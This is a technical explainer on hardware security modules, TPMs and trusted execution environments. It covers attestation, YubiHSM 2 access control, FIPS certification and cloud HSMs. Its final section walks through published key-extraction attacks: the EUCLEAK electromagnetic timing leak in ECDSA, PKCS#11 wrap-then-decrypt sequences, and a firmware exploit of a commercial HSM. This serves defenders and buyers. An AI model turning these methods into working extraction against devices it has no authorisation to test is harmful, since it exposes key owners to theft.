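# Hardware security modules and trusted execution: what they protect, how remote attestation works, and how they are broken

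## Keys, roots of trust and attackers

A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device that generates cryptographic keys, stores them inside a tamper-resistant boundary and uses them on request without releasing them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs code in a part of the processor and memory that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Banks have used HSMs for decades. TEEs reached mainstream Intel and AMD processors only around 2015, and their main market today is cloud computing, where the company that rents out a server can normally read whatever runs on it. Users of either technology rely less on software and administrators and more on hardware.

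### Encryption, signatures and certificates

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to encrypt and decrypt. It is fast enough for large amounts of data, but both sides must already share the key. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The holder signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

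A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length value (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256), and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a whole program, and changing a single bit of the program changes the hash.

Someone checking a signature needs to know who owns the public key, and can learn this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular person, company or device. The certificate's signer may need a certificate too, and so on up a chain that ends at a key the checker already trusts. Processor makers run such chains. The maker uses its root key to certify a key inside each chip, and the chip uses that key to sign statements about the software it is running.

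### Envelope encryption

Two layers of keys usually protect large stores of data. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes a typical procedure. A program generates a data key on its own machine and encrypts the data with it. It sends the data key to a key management service (KMS), which stores keys and uses or releases them according to a policy. The KMS encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key, the key encryption key, which never leaves the service. The program stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted data and keeps no unencrypted copy of the key. To read the data, it sends the wrapped key to the KMS, gets the unencrypted data key back and decrypts the data locally.

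The KMS never receives the bulk data. Google Cloud's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, which is enough for a 32-byte key but too little for a database. Replacing the wrapping key is also quick, because the owner re-encrypts only the data keys, as AWS notes in *About data encryption*. This is enough for routine key rotation, but if a thief obtains a data key in plaintext, the owner has to re-encrypt the data itself under a new key, which still doesn't protect copies the thief has already taken.

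The wrapping key is well protected, but the data key is much less so. The KMS returns the data key in plaintext to any caller the policy allows, and both the key and the data then sit in ordinary memory on the caller's machine.

### Data in use and the trusted computing base

Data at rest is data in storage, data in transit is data crossing a network, and data in use is data in memory while a processor works on it. Ordinary encryption protects data at rest and in transit well, because a disk can store data and a cable can carry it without decrypting it, but a processor needs the plain values to add or compare them. On a normal cloud server, those values are in memory that the hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, can read. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the provider's access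 to that memory as unrestricted.

TEEs exist to close this gap. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines a TEE in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as an environment in which outsiders cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the code. It compares TEEs with homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing directly on encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption needs no trusted processor to keep the data secret, but it is much slower and does not by itself show that the right computation took place.

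The two forms of TEE relevant here are enclaves, which hold part of one program (as in Intel's SGX), and confidential VMs, which hold a whole virtual machine (as in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX).

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. For a program in an ordinary rented virtual machine, the TCB includes the program, its operating system, the hypervisor, the host's operating system and firmware, and the processor. A serious flaw in any of them can break the claim. A TEE removes the host's software from the TCB. According to *SGX Secure Enclaves in Practice*, the user trusts Intel's processor, which was going to run the code anyway, and no longer has to trust the remote operating system and its administrators.

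Real deployments often include part of the host in the TCB. ANSSI says that cloud providers commonly supply the firmware that starts a confidential VM, and customers often cannot inspect or replace it. A confidential VM's TCB also includes a whole guest operating system, while a carefully written enclave's may include only a few thousand lines of code.

### Roots of trust and measured boot

However small the TCB gets, something has to check the software in it, and software can't reliably check itself. Osborn and Challener (2013) observe in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* that malware running with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch that program off. Moving the check down a layer doesn't solve the problem, because the lower layer has to be checked too. The chain of checks ends at a root of trust, the component whose correctness everything else depends on. It is usually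 a secret and some code fixed in the chip.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry standard, defines a root of trust as a component whose misbehaviour cannot be detected. A buyer can find out who made the component and which laboratory evaluated it, but beyond that must rely on the manufacturer.

The standard describes the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component that most business PCs carry as a chip on the motherboard. It contains platform configuration registers (PCRs), each the size of one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. Apart from resetting the register, which for the boot registers means restarting the machine, it can only *extend* it:

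`PCR_new = Hash(PCR_old || measurement)`

Here `||` joins two strings end to end, and the measurement is normally the hash of code that is about to run. In a measured boot, the first firmware to run after power-on hashes the next piece of code and extends a PCR with the result before starting that code. Each piece of code then does the same for the next.

Suppose a register starts at zero, the firmware measures a bootloader with hash *b*, and the bootloader measures an operating system kernel with hash *k*. The register ends at Hash(Hash(0 || *b*) || *k*). If an intruder replaces the bootloader with a malicious one whose hash is *b′*, the firmware extends the register before running it, so the register already holds Hash(0 || *b′*) when the malicious code takes control. That code can extend the register further, but a sound hash function makes it infeasible to find a measurement that produces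 the expected final value. The order of measurements also matters, since measuring *k* before *b* gives a different result.

One register can represent a boot sequence of any length this way. The machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements, and a checker can replay the log to see whether it produces the register's value.

The scheme fails if the intruder controls the first code that runs, since that code could report the good hashes while running something else. Osborn and Challener therefore want it completely write-protected. It is the only code that nothing earlier has measured, so it belongs to the root of trust.

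A TPM is a passive chip that only answers commands, and measured boot alone does not stop any software from running. Secure boot is a different mechanism, in which the firmware checks the bootloader's signature before starting it. The Trusted Computing Group explicitly allows a platform to enter an insecure state, so long as it reports that state accurately. Two TPM functions use the reported state to protect data and networks. With sealing, the TPM releases a key only while chosen PCRs hold chosen values. Microsoft's BitLocker uses this to keep a disk locked if malware has changed the bootloader. With a quote, the TPM signs its PCR values together with a fresh random number from a remote server, and the server decides whether to let the machine onto the network. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old quote from when the machine was healthy.

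A quote is an early form of remote attestation, in which a machine proves to a distant party what code it runs and on what hardware. Someone has to know which values are good, even though legitimate updates keep changing them, and later systems have the same problem.

### Three attackers

The *credential thief* has a stolen password, access token or administrator's login, and may be working remotely. The thief can do whatever the stolen account could do, which may include using a KMS to unwrap data keys. But the thief cannot copy a key that never leaves its device, so misuse of that key ends when the owner revokes the stolen credential.

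The *host attacker* controls the machine's privileged software, such as its operating system, hypervisor or BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). This could be a rogue employee of the cloud provider, or another customer who has broken out of a virtual machine on the same server. According to Costan and Devadas in *Intel SGX Explained*, SGX is meant to keep a computation secret and intact on a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious. ANSSI judges confidential computing not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, because researchers have regularly found ways around the protections since they first appeared. The agency still recommends turning on confidential VMs as an extra layer, since they make several kinds of attack harder.

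The *physical attacker* can touch the machine. Cheap attacks include pulling out memory modules or tapping the wires between memory and processor, while expensive ones involve opening the chip in a laboratory. The documents differ on whether a TEE should withstand physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts "basic" ones as in scope, including bus monitoring and reading the contents of chilled memory, and excludes only long or invasive work such as probing with an electron microscope. According to ANSSI, the hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets altogether. It is safer for a buyer to plan around the vendors' narrower promise, because the vendors decide which flaws to repair.

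Someone at the factory could also copy the secrets as they go into the chip, or a government could force the manufacturer to hand them over. Both ANSSI and the consortium treat attacks on the chip's manufacture as out of scope, and no check by the customer would reveal one.

### What stays inside the boundary

HSMs, TPMs and TEEs are easy to confuse because they all hold keys and can produce signatures. A useful way to distinguish them is by what stays inside each one.

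An HSM protects keys. The application runs elsewhere and sends the HSM requests from a fixed set of commands, such as "sign this hash". An attacker who reaches the HSM with stolen credentials or through a compromised host may be able to misuse a key for as long as the access lasts. The sealed case is meant to protect the keys from physical attacks.

A TPM stores boot measurements and some keys whose use can depend on those measurements. It does not run the owner's programs, and it cannot check whether the data it signs is correct. It also does not protect data in use. When a TPM unseals a disk key, the key goes into ordinary memory, where a host attacker can read it.

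Unlike the envelope scheme, a TEE protects whole programs together with the data they are working on. A KMS can release a data key to a program inside a TEE without the key or the decrypted data appearing in memory that the host can read. However, the program becomes part of the TCB, so an ordinary bug in it can expose everything the TEE protects. The boundary is also less tangible than an HSM's, because it consists of rules enforced by a processor that also runs the attacker's software, on shared caches and a shared power supply.

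These descriptions are about function more than physical form. The Trusted Computing Group allows a TPM to be just code running on the main processor in a special mode, and some HSMs run their owner's programs.

### From smart cards to confidential VMs

Running code inside tamper-resistant hardware began with smart cards, which put a tiny processor and memory in a plastic card. Inventors filed the first patents in the late 1960s, and banks and telephone companies were issuing the cards by the 1980s. IBM scaled the idea up with the 4758, a card that plugged into a server. Smith and Weingart (1998) wrote in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that it was meant to protect a program even from an adversary with direct physical access, and to let distant users verify that they were dealing with an authentic program on an untampered device.

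*Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) describes a complete computer with a 486 processor, sealed in a package with sensors for penetration, extreme temperature, abnormal voltage and radiation. If a sensor tripped, circuitry erased the secrets at once, because software would have reacted too slowly. The card might not have had enough power left to erase its larger flash memory, so it encrypted private data there and kept the key in the small battery-backed memory that it could wipe. After an attack, a card might still run its program, but it could no longer prove its identity. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 earned the first certificate at Level 4, the top level of the US government standard FIPS 140-1.

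The sealed package also trapped heat, which limited how fast the components inside could run. Such a device suits keys and small, valuable programs, but not the workload of a whole data centre.

The TPM's designers, by contrast, wanted it in every PC, so they aimed to add no more than a dollar to the price of the machine and gave up running programs inside the chip. The early standard also tied the TPM to one hash function, SHA-1, which cryptanalysts were already weakening in 2005. TPM 2.0 lets manufacturers change algorithms. The Trusted Computing Group still maintains it, and the latest version on the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page is from March 2026.

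SGX, which Intel shipped in 2015, moved the boundary into the main processor. *Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX)*, a 2013 blog post, describes two notable changes from TXT, Intel's previous technology. TXT required the main operating system to stop while a miniature one took over, whereas several SGX enclaves could run at once alongside other software, without trusting each other. SGX also no longer needed a TPM. A special enclave from Intel took over measurement, sealing and attestation, which left Intel as the only company to trust.

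Early enclaves shared about 128 MB of protected memory, and programmers had to split each application into a trusted and an untrusted part. AMD's SEV, introduced in 2016, encrypted the memory of whole virtual machines, so existing software could run unchanged. Today's confidential VMs run on stronger successors, SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, both from 2020. Intel dropped SGX from its new consumer processors in 2021 but kept it for servers. ANSSI found in 2025 that enclaves still had more commercial deployments because they had been available longer, but it expected most further development to go into confidential VMs.

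## What a hardware security module protects: YubiHSM 2 and cloud HSMs

Programs can use a non-extractable key through an HSM's commands, but the key never leaves the device in plaintext, so neither malware on the server nor the server's administrator can copy it.

An HSM is designed to stop attackers from copying a key, but not from using it. It signs for anyone who presents the right credential, and it cannot distinguish the hash of a company's new release from the hash of malware. Revoking a stolen credential stops further signatures, but those the thief has already obtained stay valid. Customers' computers may keep accepting them until the company revokes the signing key's certificate, and revoking it can also break the company's legitimate releases.

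Many applications reach their HSM through PKCS#11, a standard set of functions for cryptographic devices. The application refers to a key by a numeric handle, and the vendor's library translates each call into the device's own commands. In PKCS#11, "extractable" has a stricter meaning than the definition above. A key marked *sensitive* can leave the device only in wrapped form, while a key marked as not *extractable* cannot leave at all. A non-extractable key is safer against theft, but it is lost if its device breaks.

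### Sessions and permissions

The YubiHSM 2, from the security company Yubico, is a one-gram USB device that fits almost entirely inside the port. It is cheap, and its public documentation is detailed enough to show how an HSM controls who may do what.

Everything in the YubiHSM 2's permanent storage is an "object", including keys, certificates and login credentials. According to Yubico's *Core Concepts*, a device holds up to 256 objects with a combined size of 126 KB. Private and secret keys can leave the device only in encrypted form. But any session with the right permission can read "opaque" objects, which hold arbitrary data, in plaintext, so a password stored as one can be extracted.

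A program must open an encrypted session before it can do more than ask for the device's status. It logs in with an authentication key, which is usually a pair of long-lived keys shared with the device and used with AES, the standard symmetric cipher. The two sides prove to each other that they hold the pair and derive three temporary keys from it. One encrypts the messages, and the other two produce tags that reveal any tampering with commands or responses. The device destroys the temporary keys when the session ends, which happens automatically after 30 seconds without a command.

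This protects traffic on the cable or network between the application and the device. It does little against an attacker on the application's machine, who can steal the login credential or send commands through an open session.

People often derive the two AES keys from a password. The derivation repeats a hash-based function 10,000 times to slow down guessing. It also mixes in a salt, a value meant to make the same password give different keys in different places, but every device uses the same salt, the word "Yubico". An attacker can therefore compute the keys for a list of likely passwords once and try them against any YubiHSM 2, so a long random password is important. The device also accepts logins with a public-key pair. Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Auth* describes another option, which keeps the AES credentials inside a YubiKey, the company's login token.

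Three settings control what a session can do. *Domains* are 16 compartments, and every object belongs to at least one. *Capabilities* are individual permissions, such as `sign-ecdsa` for making signatures with the ECDSA algorithm. A session can perform an operation on a stored key only if all of these conditions hold:

- `domains(session) ∩ domains(key) ≠ ∅`
- `operation ∈ capabilities(session)`
- `operation ∈ capabilities(key)`

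In words, the session and the key must share a domain, and both must permit the operation. *Delegated capabilities* limit what a session can create:

`capabilities(new object) ⊆ delegated capabilities(session)`

Without this last rule, a junior operator allowed to create credentials could create one that was more powerful than their own. Nobody can add or remove an object's capabilities later, so the owner has to decide at the start whether a key will ever need a backup.

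A new YubiHSM 2 comes with one authentication key, which has every capability in every domain and whose password is "password". Yubico tells owners to delete this key before putting the device into service.

### A code-signing key with a backup

Suppose a company signs its software releases with a key in a YubiHSM 2. Its build system should be able to sign, nobody should be able to copy the key, and an administrator should be able to restore the key if the device fails. The following setup adapts an example from Yubico's *Access Control and Role Definition*.

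| Object | Domains | Capabilities | Delegated capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's authentication key | All | Create and delete credentials, create keys, export and import wrapped objects, read the log | `sign-ecdsa`, `exportable-under-wrap`, `export-wrapped`, `import-wrapped` |
| Build system's authentication key | 1 | `sign-ecdsa` | None |
| Signing key | 1 | `sign-ecdsa`, `exportable-under-wrap` | None |
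| Wrap key | 1 | `export-wrapped`, `import-wrapped` | `sign-ecdsa`, `exportable-under-wrap` |

Yubico's version omits the administrator's last two delegated capabilities. Under the company's own rule for new objects, the device would then block her from creating the wrap key.

The administrator generates the signing key inside the device and deletes the factory credential. The build system then opens a session, sends the hash of each release and gets a signature back. A thief with the build system's credential could request signatures from any key in domain 1 that permits signing, but could not export a key, create a new one or read the log.

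To back up the signing key, the administrator loads the same wrap key into the main device and a spare. The main device encrypts the signing key under the wrap key and outputs a file, which the spare decrypts internally. According to Yubico's *YubiHSM 2: Backup and Restore*, the wrap key must be accessible in the domains of every object in the backup, its delegated capabilities must include all of those objects' capabilities, and each object must have the `exportable-under-wrap` capability. A full backup leaves out any object that fails these conditions, so it is worth checking the spare before relying on it.

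Anyone who has both the backup file and the wrap key can decrypt the signing key on an ordinary computer. Yubico's *Key Splitting and Key Custodians* therefore recommends dividing the wrap key among several people with Shamir's secret sharing. Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 v2.4* gives the example of seven administrators, any four of whom can restore the key. The mathematics for that case starts with a polynomial of degree three:

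`f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³`

Here *k* is the wrap key and the other coefficients are random. The first custodian gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(7). Four points determine the polynomial, so any four custodians can calculate f(0), which is *k*. With three points, one polynomial still fits every possible value of *k*, so three custodians together learn nothing about it. (The calculation uses arithmetic in a finite field, where this holds exactly.)

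The custodians meet in person, and each records one share. According to Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Setup Tool*, that program shows the shares on the screen and never writes the wrap key to disk. However, the program splits the key on the attached computer, and the HSM has no record of the shares. The complete wrap key is briefly in that computer's memory during the ceremony and every restore, so malware there could take it. A clean computer with no network connection is a sensible precaution. Yubico has since replaced the tool, and its *YubiHSM 2 Manager* warns that the new program cannot recover shares made with the old one. A company with old shares has to keep the old software or make a new backup.

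Splitting the wrap key also does not stop an administrator who keeps all the permissions in the table from copying the signing key. She could load a second wrap key whose value she knows, export the signing key under it and decrypt the file. She has no permission to sign, but she could create a new credential that has it. To meet the requirement that nobody can copy the key, the company has to delete the administrator's authentication key after the ceremony or divide its permissions among several people. By default, the old setup tool deleted the credential used for setup. The company could still restore onto a new device, because the device comes with its own factory credential.

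Firmware 2.4 added a way to avoid handling a secret wrap key. The spare device generates an RSA key pair, and the main device encrypts the backup with the public key. The private key can stay inside the spare device, so no custodian or computer needs to hold it. But if the company loses the spare device, it can no longer read the backup. The permission to load public wrap keys also needs the same care as before.

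### Logs and key attestation

A log can reveal misuse that the permissions allow. The YubiHSM 2 logs recent commands and links the entries in a chain of hashes, much like the measurements in a TPM register, so an auditor can detect entries that were changed or removed after extraction. Each entry identifies the command and the keys involved, but not the data. A malicious signature therefore looks the same as a legitimate one in the log, so the company has to compare the entries with its build system's records.

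Command logging on the YubiHSM 2 has been off by default since firmware 2.4 because it slows the device down, although Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Product Overview* describes the log as covering every operation. Owners must switch logging on, and they can lock it on so that only a factory reset turns it off.

The log holds 62 entries. At the device's quoted speed of about 73 milliseconds per ECDSA signature, continuous signing would fill it in under five seconds, after which new entries overwrite old ones. In "force audit" mode, the device instead blocks further operations until someone has collected the log. This prevents lost entries, but it also means the company can't sign releases if its log collector breaks.

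Outsiders can check where a key came from through key attestation. Each device leaves the factory with an attestation key and a certificate that chains up to Yubico's root. On request, the device issues a certificate for another key pair, stating among other things:

- the firmware version and the device's serial number
- whether the device generated the key or someone imported it
- the key's domains and capabilities

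A customer who wants assurance about the code-signing key would check that the certificate chain ends at Yubico's root, because an owner can replace the factory attestation key. The customer would also check that the public key in the certificate matches the one that verifies the releases, then look for the origin "generated" and read the capabilities. In this example they include `exportable-under-wrap`, so the key may have copies elsewhere. A copy on the spare device is permanently marked as generated in hardware and later imported in wrapped form.

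The certificate does not list the credentials that can use the key, so it gives no evidence about how well the company guards them. Its dates are copied from the factory certificate, so they do not show when the device made the key.

### FIPS 140-3

Buyers can rarely inspect the chip themselves, so many rely on certification under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which can be devices or software. The requirements themselves are in an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, according to *FIPS 140-3 Standards* from NIST, the US standards institute. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the results and issues the certificate.

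The tests have four levels and cover eleven areas, including authentication, key management, self-tests and physical security. The physical requirements below follow AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), and the access rules for Levels 1 to 3 follow SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a vendor's guide.

| Level | Physical protection | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | No complex controls |
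| 2 | Visible signs of tampering, opaque casing | By role |
| 3 | Hard enclosure, resistance to probing, erasure of unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover or door | By individual identity |
| 4 | Tamper detection and response around the whole enclosure, protection against induced faults | By individual identity, with more than one factor |

The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the newest edition of the international standard, states that the cryptographic techniques are identical at all four levels, so a higher level does not mean stronger encryption.

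The YubiHSM 2 FIPS, a version of the device for regulated buyers, received its certificate on 3 June 2026. NIST's *Certificate #5302* (2026) rates it Level 3 overall and is valid until June 2031. The certificate covers firmware 2.4.1, and only when the owner has configured the device as its security policy requires and runs it in approved mode, which disables some older algorithms. A field in the device's attestation certificates records whether the device was in that mode.

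The certificate gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside or keys established using them. In the code-signing example, this seems to exclude both the wrap key that the custodians rebuild and the copy of the signing key on the spare device. The certificate also marks non-invasive security as not applicable. That category, the main addition in FIPS 140-3, concerns side channels, such as secrets leaking through power use or radio emissions.

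Physical protection at Level 3 also varies between devices. Unlike IBM's 4758, the YubiHSM 2 has no battery, so it cannot react to tampering while unplugged. Yubico's *FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy*, written for firmware 2.2.0, describes a single chip in hard, opaque, tamper-evident packaging. The chip's flash memory stores the keys in plaintext, so an attacker who got through the packaging would not need to decrypt them.

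The older firmware also had a Level 3 certificate, under FIPS 140-2, but it used an Infineon cryptographic library in which researchers later found a side-channel flaw. Version 2.4 uses a library that Yubico wrote itself. Firmware 2.2.0 does not accept updates, so owners had to buy a new device to get the new version. They could transfer only the keys marked `exportable-under-wrap`.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) warns that conformance does not ensure that a particular module is secure, and makes the operator responsible for the remaining risk. A certificate is good evidence that a laboratory has checked a specific version against a long list of requirements. It does not cover the build server that holds the login credential, or who gets which capabilities.

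### Cloud HSMs

A company that rents its servers usually can't plug a USB device into them and rents its HSM as well. The main services differ in how much control they give the customer.

| Service | Hardware | Who controls access | Evidence that a key came from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudHSM | HSMs reserved for one customer | The customer creates the accounts inside the HSM | The HSM's certificate chain, then the key's attributes |
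| AWS KMS | Shared HSMs run by AWS | The customer, through AWS permissions and key policies | An origin field in the key's metadata |
| Azure Managed HSM | A single-tenant pool | The customer, through Microsoft accounts and permissions local to the pool | A key attestation from the HSM |
| Google Cloud HSM (standard service) | Shared HSMs run by Google | The customer, through Google Cloud permissions | An attestation signed by the HSM |

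Using CloudHSM is the closest to owning a device. AWS maintains the hardware and makes encrypted backups, but it has no account that can use the customer's keys and cannot reset a lost administrator password. The customer has to manage users and capacity. Applications connect through PKCS#11 or similar interfaces.

With KMS, AWS runs the HSMs and the software around them. AWS says that nobody, including its own staff, can retrieve a plaintext key. But the customer logs in to AWS rather than to an HSM, and AWS's systems determine whether a request satisfies the policy. AWS therefore remains in the TCB for using a key, even if the hardware prevents copying it. Google's standard service has the same weakness. Both services are much easier to operate than a private HSM, and a company mainly worried about stolen passwords may be safer with a well-written policy on one of them than with a badly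 run private HSM.

Azure Managed HSM falls in between. To activate a pool, the customer supplies at least three public keys, which the service uses to encrypt the "security domain", a file needed to rebuild the pool after a disaster. The customer chooses how many of the matching private keys are needed to decrypt the file, an arrangement similar to the use of custodians for a YubiHSM 2. If the customer loses too many of these keys, Microsoft cannot recover the file. Microsoft still runs the login system that identifies the pool's administrators.

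All of these providers can interrupt the service or lose the hardware, so a customer who must not lose access needs a backup that works elsewhere.

The last column of the table matters most to a customer who does not want to take the provider's word. Google's attestations come with certificate chains from both Google and the HSM's manufacturer, so a customer can check a key's origin without relying on Google alone. In KMS, AWS reports the key's origin in a field that the HSM does not sign. On CloudHSM, the customer can verify the hardware's certificates before setting up the first account, and later query the HSM to check whether it generated a given key itself.

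### Speed and price

Yubico sells the standard YubiHSM 2 for $650. It quotes 73 milliseconds for an ECDSA signature on the common P-256 curve and about 139 milliseconds for a signature with a 2,048-bit RSA key, or roughly 14 and 7 signatures a second, respectively. That is plenty for software releases but not for a busy website that needs a signature for every new connection. A slow task, such as generating a long RSA key, also holds up every other session. The low speed offers little protection against a thief, who could still collect more than a million ECDSA signatures in a day.

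The YubiHSM 2 is too slow for bulk data. Its USB connection runs at 12 megabits per second, so sending it a terabyte would take more than a week, not counting encryption or the return trip. With envelope encryption, the HSM handles only the data key, which takes about 10 milliseconds to wrap, and the server's own processor can decrypt the terabyte at gigabytes per second.

Cloud services have faster hardware but encourage customers to divide the work in the same way. AWS KMS accepts at most 4,096 bytes in a direct encryption request and charges per key and per request. CloudHSM and Azure Managed HSM charge by the hour even when idle, so they best suit customers who need control of the hardware or run enough operations to spread the cost.

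## How HSM keys have been extracted or misused

Researchers have extracted keys from HSMs and similar devices by measuring signals that leak from the chip, by sending permitted commands in an order that exposes the key, and by exploiting bugs in the device's software. An attacker with a valid login can also misuse a key without extracting it, by asking the HSM for signatures. Extraction is worse because a thief with a copy of the key can sign on any computer. The HSM doesn't log those signatures, and revoking the thief's login doesn't prevent them.

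### A timing leak in Infineon's chips

Infineon, a German chipmaker, sells security chips for passports, bank cards and login tokens, and a cryptographic library that runs on them. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the timing of one step in the library's ECDSA signatures was enough to reveal the private key.

To sign a message with hash *h*, ECDSA picks a fresh random number *k*, called a nonce, and computes two numbers. The first, *r*, comes from multiplying a fixed point on an elliptic curve by *k*. The second uses the private key *d*:

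`s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N`

Here *N* is a public constant of the curve, and *k⁻¹* is the inverse of *k*, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* modulo *N*. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Only *k* and *d* are secret, so anyone who learns the nonce of a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

`d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod N`

Infineon's code found the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides *N* by the number, then the number by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. The number of divisions depends on which number is being inverted. Modulo 17, inverting 16 takes two divisions and inverting 5 takes three. On Infineon's chips, each division also took longer when the two numbers differed more in length. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe held just above it, and could identify and time the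 individual divisions in the recording.

The timings rule out most guesses at the number. Roche's program guesses the first few bits, simulates the first divisions and discards every guess whose timings do not fit the recording. It then extends the remaining guesses by a few bits and repeats the test until it has the whole number.

As a countermeasure, Infineon's chip multiplied the nonce by a random mask before the inversion, so the recording revealed only the masked nonce. But the mask was just 32 bits long, and a computer can find the right one in seconds. If the mask had been as long as the nonce, Roche could not have learned anything about the nonce from the masked value.

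Roche worked out the timing patterns on a cheap smart card with a similar chip, on which he could load his own keys. Then he turned to a YubiKey 5Ci, a login token whose key he did not know. With the case open, he recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes and selected the six easiest to analyse. Five of the six yielded the private key. The basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, though he believes it was unnecessary. The analysis took about 24 hours, most of it manual work, but he expects better software to cut that to under an hour. A thief would need the device only for the recording and could then return it, although Roche did not look for a reliable way to open and reclose the case.

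The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years. In that time, the chips and the vulnerable code went through about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Most of these evaluations were at the scheme's highest level for resistance to attack.

YubiHSM 2 firmware before version 2.4.0 used the same library. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) lists those versions as affected, though Roche did not attack a YubiHSM. An attacker would need the device and a login credential with permission to sign with the target key, because the leak occurs only during signing. Yubico rates the flaw as moderate, with a CVSS severity score of 4.9 out of 10. Someone with that credential could already request signatures, but the attack would give them a copy of the key that still works after the owner has revoked the credential and recovered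 the device.

Yubico recommends using RSA or Ed25519 signing keys instead of ECDSA on devices with the older firmware. Infineon has lengthened the mask to full size, but most chips already in use cannot install a new library.

### Wrapping a key and then decrypting it

The PKCS#11 interface lets an application assign roles to each key. A key with the *wrap* role can encrypt other keys for export, and one with the *decrypt* role can turn ciphertext back into plaintext. If a single key *W* has both roles, an attacker who can send commands to the HSM can extract a sensitive key *K* in two steps:

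1. Wrap *K* under *W*. The HSM outputs *K* in encrypted form.
2. Decrypt that output with *W*. The HSM outputs *K* in plaintext.

The HSM allows both commands, and when it runs the second, it cannot detect that the data it is decrypting is a key. *Secure your PKCS#11 token against API attacks!* describes a variant of this attack that needs only one key, which the attacker wraps under itself.

Forbidding the combination, and making roles permanent so that nobody can use them one after the other, blocks the two steps above but not a sequence described by Bortolozzo and colleagues. Suppose a stored key can both encrypt data and *unwrap* keys, which means decrypting an incoming key and storing it. The attacker makes up a key and has the HSM encrypt it and then unwrap the result, so the HSM now contains a key that the attacker knows. The attacker gives it the wrap role, wraps *K* under it and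 decrypts the output on an ordinary computer. The administrator in the code-signing example could do much the same by loading a wrap key of her own. An attacker can also unwrap one key twice and give each copy a different role, which gets around a rule that applies to each copy separately.

Secgroup, a research group at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, and the French institute INRIA tested real products for such flaws. Their tool, Tookan, tests which functions a device supports and builds a model of them. A model checker then systematically searches the model for a sequence of commands that exposes a key, and Tookan tries any sequence it finds on the device. *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens* (2010) reports that nine of the 17 commercial tokens tested were vulnerable and the other eight had severely restricted functions. Every device that could wrap sensitive keys was open to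 attack. Some simply returned a sensitive key in plaintext on request, which the standard forbids.

These were USB tokens and smart cards, so the proportion may not hold for the larger HSMs in data centres. But the team also found the wrap-then-decrypt attack on a software simulator of an Eracom HSM.

A safe configuration must restrict the roles of every key from the moment it enters the device, including keys that arrive by unwrapping. The 2010 team produced one that needed no new cryptography, although *A provably secure PKCS#11 configuration without authenticated attributes* later criticised its security guarantees for assuming a weak attacker. In *A formally verified configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the cloud*, Focardi and Luccio (2021) found that the latest version of PKCS#11 still allowed all the known flaws. Their solution separates the HSM's users as well as its keys,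 so an attacker who takes over the application cannot carry out the known attacks. They proved the design correct with Tamarin, a tool for checking security protocols, and showed how to set it up on a commercial cloud HSM.

### Bugs in the HSM's own software

An attacker who can change the program that enforces an HSM's roles can bypass them. In 2019 the security team of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, took over an HSM without logging in. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes the target as a card from an unnamed major vendor, installed in an ordinary Linux server. Major banks and large cloud providers commonly use that vendor's products, according to the abstract of the team's conference talk, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules*. The team assumed an attacker with access to the host but none of the HSM's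 passwords.

The vendor let customers run their own modules on the HSM, and the team used this feature to study the software on its test unit. The operating system kernel dated from 2009. The process that handled messages from outside ran with full privileges, so a serious bug there could expose the whole device.

Researchers looked for bugs in an HSM using a fuzzer, a program that sends randomly altered messages to a system and watches for failures. They tested the PKCS#11 functions that the HSM accepts before login and found about 14 memory bugs. One of these let them run their own code on the HSM without a password and read all of its flash memory. The HSM encrypted the sensitive keys stored there, but under a single key that code running inside the device could retrieve, so the team obtained every key. Tamper resistance did not stop the attack because it arrived over the same connection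 as normal requests.

A separate flaw in how the HSM checked firmware signatures let the team install altered firmware with a backdoor that survived later updates. The altered firmware also weakened the random number generator so that the HSM's future keys would be predictable. The vendor has since fixed the reported bugs in a firmware update, but an owner who suspects an earlier break-in can't rely on that update and would be wise to replace the device and its keys.

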